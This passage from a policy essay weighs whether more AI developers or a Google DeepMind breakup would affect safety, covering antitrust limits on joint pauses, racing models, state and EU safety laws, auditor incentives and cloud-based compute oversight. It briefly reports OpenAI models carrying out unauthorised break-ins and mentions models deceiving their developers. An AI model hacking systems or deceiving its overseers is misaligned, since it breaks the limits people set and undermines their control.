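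FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson had also questioned the companies' sincerity, because they were asking both for more safety regulation and for permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). He does not oppose all cooperation between competitors. As a commissioner in 2024, he voted against withdrawing the guidelines.

The administration had other reasons to say no. It argued that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. It also likes having many developers. In March, White House official Ryan Baasch said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He was pleased that they kept overtaking each other, which a pause would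 be meant to stop.

*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a narrower July bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, that would exempt developers from antitrust law when they share information on threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill. An exemption for sharing information wouldn't make a joint pause legal.

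Most antitrust experts who answered a November survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

### Fear of meeting, and fear of a cartel

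One critic of a DeepMind breakup predicted in 2024 that antitrust action would make executives afraid to discuss slowing down. A September 2026 lawsuit gave them a concrete reason to be afraid. It accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow development, which could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The accusation is unproven, but even a company that wins such a case has to pay for its defense.

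This lawsuit arose without a breakup, so leaving Google intact wouldn't remove the fear. A breakup could still increase it, because a government that had just split up Google to promote competition might seem more likely to prosecute the resulting companies for cooperating. If Congress ordered the breakup, it could reduce that risk by stating in the same law which safety talks are legal.

Antimonopoly campaigners worry more about what the companies might agree to. Hanley and Rao, who consider the exemption request a ruse, want rules for how companies conduct safety talks. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout objects that AI companies want immunity from collusion law, their own regulator and freedom from state laws all at once. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous,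 but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down.

An agreement not to go beyond today's capabilities could protect the leading companies from competition, even if they sincerely wanted more safety. A newcomer usually needs a better or cheaper model to win customers from an established company. Under the agreement, it could match the leaders' capabilities but not exceed them. The leaders could also spend less on training while customers kept paying for existing models.

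Technical cooperation among European carmakers, for example, hurt the public. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The three companies had met regularly to discuss the technology, then agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Daimler wasn't fined because it had revealed the cartel.

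Only three corporate groups took part, and a larger number might have found it harder to agree. The same is probably true of AI developers. Having more of them could prevent companies from agreeing to a useful pause, but also from agreeing to avoid expensive safety measures. The effect depends on what the companies would have agreed to, which is a strong reason for someone outside the industry to be present when they negotiate.

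Outsiders could judge a pause by how it starts and ends. A pause that begins when a model fails a published test and ends when independent evaluators confirm a fix is easier to justify than a fixed delay that suits every participant's sales plans. A supervisor could also require the agreement to be open to new developers and to prohibit any discussion of prices or customers.

### Talks run by the government

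An official's presence doesn't make an agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that a group of oil companies would have no immunity even if federal officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. Congress has to authorize an exception, as it did in the Defense Production Act. That law lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and protects companies that follow the approved terms. Officials supervise the meetings, and antitrust enforcers monitor them. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the law to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It isn't clear that the act could cover a pause in AI development.

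Government talks would make a larger group of developers easier to monitor. If five developers check on each other, there are ten pairs, and a sixth adds five more. If evaluators inside each company reported to one agency instead, a sixth developer would add only one company to inspect, and rivals wouldn't have to show each other their unreleased models. A letter on an Assembly member's page (New York State Assembly, 2026) similarly asks developers to negotiate a framework for pacing that third parties can verify.

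An agency could also set one date for all companies to stop, so that none would have to stop first. That would help with the distrust described in *Racing to Ruin* if the companies believed the agency would catch any that continued.

Talks alone don't reduce the reward for cheating, which grows with the number of companies, and they don't stop a developer from refusing to join. The White House persuaded several developers to sign a voluntary accord in September 2026, but a company can leave such an accord when leaving becomes profitable. Officials would need legal power to punish cheating and to bind companies that refuse to join.

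But not every developer has to join at the start. If the three clear leaders agreed to slow down, a laboratory six months behind them could keep working for about six months before it threatened the agreement. A weak replacement for DeepMind would therefore be less of an obstacle than two strong halves of a divided DeepMind, because the others would need both halves to agree immediately.

Moonshot poses the same problem with or without a breakup, and an American agency can't send evaluators into a Chinese company without China's consent. A longer pause would need the international agreement that Amodei leaves to his third step.

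## Whether mandatory safety rules cancel the effect of more competitors

A law can make every developer do what the companies would struggle to agree on among themselves. Some people therefore think that safety depends on rules that bind everyone, and that it is the wrong reason either to break up integrated companies or to protect them. Once those rules exist, they say, lawmakers can decide how many companies there should be and who should own them based on prices, privacy and political power.

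Under a principle associated with the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, a government with several goals needs at least as many policy tools. A breakup might make a laboratory more or less careful, but a law requiring a safety test applies whoever owns the laboratory. OpenAI itself has asked for binding rules. According to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), the company's June 2026 blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into a federal framework.

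### How a penalty changes the choice

This example uses the two companies from Askell and colleagues' collective action problem, with the same invented payoffs, but adds a regulator that penalizes any company that skips its safety tests. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

| | Rival does its tests | Rival skips its tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Company does its tests** | 3 | 0 |
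| **Company skips them, no penalty** | 4 | 1 |
| **Company skips them, expected penalty of 2** | 2 | −1 |

With the penalty, a company that skips its tests loses 1 instead of gaining 1, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore do their tests and earn 3 each, without having to trust each other. If a company in a larger industry would still gain only 1 by skipping tests, adding a sixth developer would not change this result.

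But more rivals may increase the gain from breaking a rule. If it rose from 1 to 2, an expected penalty of 2 would only cancel it out. A larger industry also needs more inspectors. Suppose an agency has enough staff for a 30 percent chance of catching a violation at each of five developers. If the same staff had to cover six, the chance would fall to 25 percent, and the fine needed to deter a gain of 1 would rise from about 3.3 to 4. A company close to bankruptcy might ignore even that fine because it couldn't pay it.

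*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models when such rules are necessary. Its race resembles the one in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, with unsafe development 1.5 times as fast as safe development. If the winner's prize is large and can be won soon, the companies do better as a group by developing safely when the risk of disaster is above 33 percent. However, without a regulator, they tend to choose safety only when the risk is above 78 percent. Between those levels, a safety rule makes them better off.

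In this model, rules are necessary up to a higher level of risk when there are more than two companies, because a larger group is more likely to include a company that skips precautions and wins. This result supports regulation, but not the idea that the number of companies is irrelevant.

Han and colleagues also found that safety rules can do harm. When the risk of disaster is below 33 percent, the companies do better by taking the risk, and a rule only slows them down. But Han and colleagues measured welfare by the companies' average payoffs. The public might still want a rule at much lower risk, since a disaster could hurt people who had no share in the gains.

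A strict safety rule could also reduce the number of companies. Tsoy found that a legal minimum makes AI providers and their customers invest more in safety, but that a strict one reduces their profits and might drive a provider out of the market. Small developers would probably leave first. Compliance costs of $500 million a year, for example, would take 1 percent of revenue at a company that earned $50 billion, but 25 percent at one that earned $2 billion. A breakup followed by a strict safety law might leave the industry about as concentrated as it was before the breakup.

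### Safety work and speed

A safety floor is a legal minimum of safety work that binds every developer, but it doesn't limit how fast they make their models more capable. Gan shows how much this matters by calculating how three racing developers would respond if they had to spend a larger share of their computing on safety research.

| Computing spent on safety | Computing spent on capability research while racing | Chance of catastrophe while racing | Chance of catastrophe at a common pace |
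|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Increasing safety work fivefold reduces the chance of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points. If the three developers also adopt the common pace that maximizes their joint profits, the chance falls by almost 50 more points.

The floor achieves so little partly because safety research has diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of what developers learn about safety needs no dedicated computing, and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing they spend on it. With five times the computing, they learn only 1.6 times as fast. Developers also respond to the floor by racing harder. When the floor is 25 percent, they put all their remaining computing into capability research and leave none for customers. Real companies wouldn't go that far, because they need revenue from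 customers, a need the model leaves out.

Better techniques for safety research have a similar effect. If the research became 25 percent more productive and developers kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because developers speed up in response, it falls only to 66 percent.

Even so, a floor could outweigh the effect of another competitor. In Gan's main case, a fourth developer raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent if there is no floor. With a 25 percent floor, the chance would stay at 53.6 percent, because three developers are already going as fast as the floor allows. In the version where each developer adds its own fixed amount of danger, the chance with four developers at that speed would be about 64 percent, which is higher than with three developers under the same floor but lower than with three and no floor.

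Gan also finds that a common speed limit delaying the most powerful AI by no more than 12 months would lower the chance to 47 percent, without any increase in the share of computing spent on safety. That is slightly better than the result with the 25 percent floor.

Rules also need to cover every developer. If one of the three slowed to the common pace and the other two were free to choose their own, those two would cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing. The chance of catastrophe would be 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three slowed down.

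A California bill would combine minimum safety requirements with limits on the speed of AI development. State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, it would limit the computing that companies can use. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, says in *RTFB* (2026) that the limit on computing for AI research would be a share of each developer's computing. The bill would also set minimum spending on safety and security, and make developers wait before using a new model for AI research. An additional developer would still add its own research, but it couldn't spend a larger share of its computing on research than the law allowed, even to catch up.

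### The rules that apply now

Developers in December 2026 have to follow several laws, and some have also made voluntary promises to the White House.

| Rule | Who it covers | Highest penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
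| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Strictest duties presumed to apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI | None | Voluntary; first deadlines December 31, 2026, and January 31, 2027 |

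An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, so the thresholds measure how much computing went into training.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

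SB 53 doesn't specify which tests developers must run or how safe a model must be. Developers write their own frameworks, and the state can penalize them for violating those frameworks. A developer can limit the testing it must do by promising few tests, so the law sets a minimum for disclosure more than for safety work.

SB 53 also didn't cover the break-ins by OpenAI's models in the law's first year, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury or fits another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad.

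New York's RAISE Act has similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The final law dropped an earlier version's ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three states. The Obernolte-Trahan bill would override these laws if enacted.

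The EU AI Act comes closest to a safety floor. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce risks to society. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties and generally calls for outside experts to evaluate a model before its release. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show in another way that it does.

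On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for four layers of protection at each company: internal controls that monitor models for dangers, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that reviews the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

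By December 31, each company is supposed to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls should meet minimum internal standards by January 31, and that the companies will "aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

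Gan applied the racing model to the accord and concluded that it would not slow the race. The accord doesn't restrict how much computing a developer spends on capability research, so each developer benefits as much as before from speeding up. The audits could still reduce danger by improving safety work, although developers would offset about a quarter to a third of that reduction by going faster. Making the accord legally binding would not slow the race either, because each company would still choose its own speed.

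### Whether a new company would be covered

SB 53 would cover a separate Google DeepMind in most circumstances, since the laboratory has trained very large models and Gemini brings in a lot of revenue. But there could be a gap in its first year. The law's $500 million threshold is based on the previous calendar year's revenue, including that of affiliates (companies under common control). A company that a court created in January could argue that it had no revenue the year before and no longer had an affiliate. A judge might reject this argument, but lawmakers could rule it out by stating that a new company inherits the duties of the business it came from.

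The threshold is a bigger problem when newcomers have rich investors, because they could train a frontier model before earning $500 million a year. They would still have to publish basic information about a new model and report critical incidents, but they wouldn't need a safety framework or face SB 53's fines, which apply only to large developers. If a breakup encouraged many such companies to enter, the law would restrict them less than it restricts Google.

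The EU threshold depends on computing rather than revenue, so the act would apply to a separate DeepMind immediately, but the maximum fine would be much smaller. Alphabet's revenue was about $400 billion in 2025, so a 3 percent fine would be $12 billion if regulators count the whole group. For a separate laboratory with revenue of $10 billion, the limit would be $300 million. Suppose that skipping a month of tests is worth $200 million to either company. The maximum fine would deter Alphabet if the chance of paying it were above 2 percent, but would deter the laboratory only if the chance were above 67 percent.

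California's fines are too small to deter either company in this example. A company that was certain to be caught and fined $1 million would still gain $199 million by breaking the law. Its managers might still obey the law to avoid a scandal or a lawsuit. But the table of payoffs works only if the penalty is larger than the gain, and American penalties are far smaller.

The accord covers only the companies that signed it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed for Google, so a separate DeepMind would have to decide whether to join. It might not, since Microsoft and Amazon did not sign even though their heads attended the White House lunch where the other companies agreed to the accord (Stan 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

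A more basic objection to the view that rules can make industry structure irrelevant is that powerful companies may be able to weaken the rules. Mark Zuckerberg, who heads an integrated company, came up with the idea for the accord and circulated the draft, and the accord has no penalties. California's legislature also weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). If so, lawmakers can't assume that strong rules will exist and then decide on a breakup separately.

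A breakup wouldn't necessarily remove that influence, since independent developers lobby too. But the objection does affect the order in which lawmakers should act. They could pass a safety law before a breakup, so that the new companies would start under it.

### Airlines after 1978

American airlines are a good test of whether safety rules still work when competition increases. Until 1978 a federal board decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act removed most of these controls, and dozens of new airlines started flying. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept its power over safety, and an airline still needed an FAA certificate to operate.

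Flying continued to get safer after the US deregulated airlines in 1978, although many people had expected airlines to save money on maintenance. From February 2009 to January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. This shows that an excellent safety record is possible under fierce price competition, but not that competition did no harm to safety. Flying had also been getting safer before 1978, thanks to better aircraft, navigation and training, and it might have improved faster with less competition.

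Nancy Rose's 1990 paper on 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 found that airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents, and that the connection was strongest among the smaller of these airlines. They all had to meet federal safety standards, so the standards evidently didn't stop finances from affecting safety. An airline can obey every rule and still put off replacing a worn part until the rule requires it. Bad management could also explain some of the connection, since it can cause both losses and accidents.

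New airlines are the closest equivalent to a developer created by a breakup, and the evidence on their safety is mixed. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins found in 1989 that passengers faced a much higher risk of death on new jet airlines than on established ones, but fatal crashes were so rare that the difference came from only a few. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler looked at a wider range of safety measures in the same period and found no significant difference.

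The airline ValuJet shows how a new company can grow faster than its regulator can oversee it. It began flying in 1993 with two planes and had about 50 by early 1996. It kept costs down partly by contracting out its maintenance. In February 1996, FAA staff recommended that the agency consider reassessing whether ValuJet was fit to fly, but the airline kept operating. In May, one of its planes caught fire and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had put improperly packed oxygen generators in the cargo hold. Investigators blamed the contractor, ValuJet's supervision of it, and the FAA.

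The airline record is encouraging for a breakup only if AI has a comparable regulator. Before competition increased, the FAA already had decades of experience and detailed technical standards, and it could ground an airline. SB 53 and the accord provide nothing like this, although the EU act comes closer and Jayapal's framework would come closer still. Airlines also lose passengers after a crash, and they can learn from accidents that kill hundreds of people, while an AI regulator may not have smaller disasters to learn from.

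### Auditors that need to please their customers

Rules may fail if companies choose who checks their compliance. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied this problem in a 2013 paper on vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where car owners take their vehicles to private garages for testing. They used records of 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages.

Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer after failing the customer's car, which gave them a reason to be lenient. The state limited what garages could charge, so they couldn't easily compete on price. New garages seemed to use leniency to attract their first customers. Competition therefore benefited car owners but harmed the people who breathed the exhaust.

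The accord has a similar weakness because each AI company hires its own auditor. If several auditing firms compete for the work, a developer can avoid the strictest. But the study is about competition among testers, while a breakup would increase the number of companies being tested. That could make auditors more independent, because an auditor with six equally large clients would lose a sixth of its revenue if one left, compared with a third if it had three.

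Changing who chooses and pays auditors can greatly reduce false reporting. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the private auditors who checked their pollution, and many auditors falsely reported that it was just below the legal limit. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to a randomly selected group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

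The effect of safety rules also depends on how a government rewards auditors. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that choose whether to invest in good methods for detecting unsafe AI development. If the government pays them only for the violations they catch, a regulator that invests in good methods earns nothing once companies respond by behaving safely. It then has no reason to keep investing, and the companies can go back to skipping precautions.

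Bova and colleagues recommend paying private regulators whether or not they find a violation, but withholding the money if they miss one they should have caught. This rewards them for deterring unsafe work as well as for discovering it. The government couldn't leave all the testing to these regulators, because it would need its own experts to find the violations they missed. It could apply this system to every developer above a computing threshold, including any newly created by a breakup.

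## Cloud providers without AI models as enforcers of safety terms

A developer can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, but it can't train a frontier model without tens of thousands of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, and a new developer would almost certainly have to rent too. The companies that own the chips could therefore enforce safety rules by refusing to rent to developers that break them.

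The largest cloud companies are awkward enforcers of safety terms because they have their own AI models or own shares in their customers. Vertical separation could turn them into neutral compute providers, which own no AI model business and serve all developers on the same terms.

### From checking customers to suspending them

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how cloud companies could help enforce AI rules. Governments already use other businesses this way. Airlines must check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks must look for money laundering.

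A cloud company would start by identifying any customer that wanted enough chips to train a frontier model. Few customers want that many, so the company could investigate each one thoroughly, including who ultimately owns it.

Next, the provider would look for very large training runs. Its billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the computing the customer could have done. For example, 50,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take 23 days at full speed to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, or 58 days at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed.

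The company would also need to know whether the customer was training a model or running one for users. Training tends to keep the chips steadily busy and exchanging data with one another, but not much with the outside world. Software that looked for such patterns in a set of more than 3,000 computing jobs could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that commercial data centers are more varied and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs a year, of which 20 are frontier training runs. Software that was wrong 5 percent of the time would catch 19 of them but also flag 49 other jobs, so most of its warnings would be false. The provider would have to ask customers about all 68 flagged jobs.

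Before allowing a run above the threshold, the provider could demand proof that the developer had notified the government or obtained its approval, which might depend on safety tests. If the provider's records contradicted the developer's declarations, the provider would report the developer to the government and could also limit or suspend the service.

| What a regulator may want to know | Can the provider tell? |
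|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Usually, if it checks thoroughly |
| How much computing the customer used | Yes |
| Whether a very large job is training a model or running one | Probably |
| Which model is running | Not without seeing the customer's code or data |
| Whether the developer ran a particular safety test | Not without seeing the customer's code or data |

The last two rows show a serious limitation. A developer could hand over a false test report, and nothing in the provider's records would contradict it. Special hardware might eventually let a developer prove that it ran a certain test without revealing its code, but in 2024 this technique still needed a lot of work.

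Suspension is also imprecise, because a provider can easily close a customer's whole account but can't single out one dangerous model among several. Closing OpenAI's account would cut off hospitals and businesses that use its older models, so the threat might not be believable. Stopping a training cluster would do much less harm to third parties, which makes providers more useful as enforcers before a model's release than after it.

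### What has become law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report such runs by foreign customers. The rule the department proposed in January 2024 would have required cloud companies to have a program for identifying foreign customers and a system for reporting their training runs (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). It would also have let the commerce secretary prohibit or set conditions on customers from certain foreign jurisdictions (Arnold & Porter, 2024).

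President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

California came closer to the full design in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who could train a frontier model and to be able to shut down those customers' computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which California adopted the next year, puts no such duties on cloud companies.

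A federal rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, uses data centers to control who can train AI, but for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from evading limits on chip exports by renting the chips in another country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know a data center will use them to provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license.

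Data center operators therefore have a strong reason to find out who their customers are and how much computing each one uses. But the rule depends on where a customer is based, so an American developer can still rent as many chips as it likes without showing the cloud company any safety test results.

### The Vanderbilt blueprint

The most detailed plan for creating neutral providers is a sample bill by Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) proposes giving cloud companies 12 months to leave the businesses of making and selling AI models, AI applications and software that customers use online. Microsoft would have to separate Azure from its AI models and the online version of Office. A cloud company could still use AI to improve its own operations.

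The ban covers any "beneficial interest" in an AI business, which the bill defines as access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. Amazon's non-voting shares in Anthropic might not meet that definition. If they don't, Amazon's cloud business could qualify as separate even though Amazon would still profit when Anthropic beat the cloud's other customers.

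The second duty is neutrality, which means a cloud company couldn't discriminate between "similarly situated users" in access, price or quality. It couldn't give scarce chips to an affiliate first, offer free credits, or give discounts to customers that promise to spend a certain amount. It would also have to publish its prices, its order of priority when chips are short, and its policies on denying service.

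Other parts of the bill would make it easier and cheaper to move data between clouds, keep foreign adversaries from controlling American cloud companies, and add cloud computing to the government's list of critical infrastructure. The last part would order the Commerce Department to finish its 2024 rule on identifying foreign customers, but leave out the reports on large AI training runs. Ramzanali notes that civil society groups objected to those reports because they didn't address proven risks and would be hard to administer.

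So the blueprint would create neutral providers but remove a duty they would need in order to enforce safety rules. This is consistent with Ramzanali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, which recommends starting from the idea that AI is a normal technology to which proven policies apply. Heim and colleagues have nearly the opposite emphasis, since their plan depends on reporting and they mention antitrust limits on partnerships between cloud companies and developers only as a possible help. A legislator could combine the two proposals, but would first have to decide when a neutral provider may turn a customer away.

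### Equal service and the power to refuse

A duty to serve everyone prevents a cloud company from denying a developer chips, but a power to refuse unsafe customers could let it do so on the pretext of safety. For example, a cloud company that owns shares in one developer could delay a rival's training run by three months, citing vague "safety concerns", and a court would struggle to tell whether the concerns were real.

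American railroads have faced a similar conflict, because they generally have to carry any lawful cargo at a reasonable price. Union Pacific didn't want to carry chlorine from Utah to Texas and Louisiana, because it considered such long trips needlessly dangerous when buyers could get chlorine nearby. In 2009 the federal board that regulates railroads told it to quote a price anyway. Other agencies set the safety standards for tank cars and tracks, and the railroad couldn't impose a stricter rule by refusing the cargo.

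A licensing system would work much the same way for AI. A public agency would decide whether a developer had done enough testing, and the cloud company would only check that the developer had a license. Refusing an unlicensed developer wouldn't be discrimination, because it wouldn't be in a similar position to a licensed one. The blueprint also describes its neutrality rule as protecting "lawful and reasonable use", which wouldn't include training a model without a required license. The main drawback is that someone has to create a competent agency first. The charters in Jayapal's framework are the nearest American proposal.

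Without licenses, cloud companies could publish conditions that apply to all customers. For example, they might require any customer planning a run above 10²⁶ operations to submit a report from an approved outside tester. The blueprint already requires cloud companies to publish their policies on denying service, so a developer could see the conditions in advance and complain if a provider applied them unevenly.

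But each provider would write its own conditions, and some might be weak. If the three big cloud companies agreed on common conditions, they could face an antitrust lawsuit for jointly refusing to deal with a customer. Conditions set by law would avoid both problems. The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* proposes a regulator that could be adapted for this. It would ensure that clouds were open to everyone on fair terms, and would audit and stress-test them for safety. Those tests concern the cloud itself, so Congress would have to extend the regulator's powers to AI training.

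The sample bill would also need an exception for safety checks. It bars cloud companies from using private information about their customers' computing for business decisions unrelated to providing or improving cloud services. This rule is meant to stop them from copying their customers' products, but a suspended developer could argue that the provider had broken it by studying the developer's power use and network traffic.

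### Whether a neutral provider would be strict

Google rents chips to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. It could enforce safety terms loosely to protect its investment, or use them to hold back a rival of Gemini. Heim and colleagues think a cloud company and a developer with close financial ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both profit from rapid progress.

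Separation would weaken that incentive but not remove it. A cloud company without models still sells computing power, and developers buy more of it when they race. It might not care whether Anthropic or OpenAI wins, but it would have a reason to want both to develop models as fast as possible.

A cloud provider would also be reluctant to lose a large customer. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon averages roughly $1 billion a month over ten years. A provider that suspended such a customer would risk losing it to another cloud, and the blueprint's rules on moving data would make leaving easier. Providers might then compete by enforcing their safety terms leniently, as New York's garages did with emissions tests.

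Banks have the same problem. They generally don't own their customers' businesses, they must by law report suspicious payments, and government supervisors check that they do. Even so, TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to failings that had let criminals launder hundreds of millions of dollars, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Cloud companies would need similar supervision, with fines larger than the profit from keeping a careless customer. Amazon has enforced its own terms before, for instance when it stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021 over violent posts, but Parler was a tiny customer compared with Anthropic.

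### Chips outside the scheme

Meta trains models in its own data centers, so no cloud company could refuse it service. The Vanderbilt blueprint deliberately leaves out companies that use only their own computing. SpaceX might be covered because it rents its Colossus supercomputer to Anthropic. If so, it would have to stop renting out the supercomputer or give up Grok.

Heim and colleagues want the rules to apply to in-house data centers too. They suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers, because a company can't be trusted to police itself. If safety terms applied only to rented chips, developers would have another reason to build their own data centers. Jayapal's separation rule might prevent them from doing so, depending on how Congress defined infrastructure.

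A developer could also split a training run among several providers so that none saw all of it. Heim and colleagues argue that this is hard when the threshold is just above today's largest models, because the next generation usually needs about ten times as much computing. Keeping each provider's share below the threshold would then take more than ten providers. But a run 50 percent above the threshold would need only two. Anthropic already rents computing from Google, Amazon and SpaceX for ordinary business reasons, so each sees only part of what it does. An agency would have to collect and add up the figures from every provider.

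Developers could also rent chips abroad. The November rule shows that the US government is willing to set conditions on the use of American chips in other countries, and these could include safety conditions. Heim and colleagues discuss a version in which countries could buy the best chips only if they oversaw their own data centers. This would work only while those countries had no good alternative to American chips, and it might encourage them to develop one.

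Open-weight models are harder to control. Once Moonshot has published one, a cloud provider can't tell it apart from other models without looking at the customer's data. A provider could intervene only while Moonshot was training the model. If Moonshot trained it in China on its own chips, no American provider would be involved.

### Power over the off switch

Amazon, Microsoft and Google would still dominate the cloud market without their AI businesses. A duty to enforce safety terms would give the three companies power over almost every developer that rents computing capacity. The cost of complying could also keep smaller cloud companies from entering the market, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge.

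Governments might use cloud providers' power to cut off AI developers for purposes other than safety. In December 2010, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic messages, soon after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff had asked the company about it. Amazon said WikiLeaks had broken its terms and denied that the government's inquiry was the reason. An official who wanted to punish an AI developer could put similar pressure on its cloud provider, and the developer could lose its place among the leaders after a few weeks without chips.

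Legislators could reduce this danger by listing the permitted reasons for a suspension and giving developers a quick appeal to a court. They could also require cloud providers to get an order from the safety agency before suspending a developer, except in an emergency. These protections would slow enforcement, so the law would need to define an emergency clearly.

### When the scheme would offset more racing

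Enforcement through cloud providers would be easier to extend than direct inspection if a breakup led to more AI developers. An agency that inspects developers needs more staff for each new one, but cloud companies already measure every customer's computing automatically, so a new developer that rented its chips would only add another account. Newcomers would be among the easiest developers to cover, since few could afford their own data centers.

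Suspension could also deter violations that current fines don't. Suppose skipping a month of tests is worth $200 million to a developer, and a month without chips would cost it $1 billion. The threat of suspension would deter the developer if the chance of it were above 20 percent. This assumes that someone can detect the missing tests. The provider can't, so independent evaluators would still have to work inside the developer.

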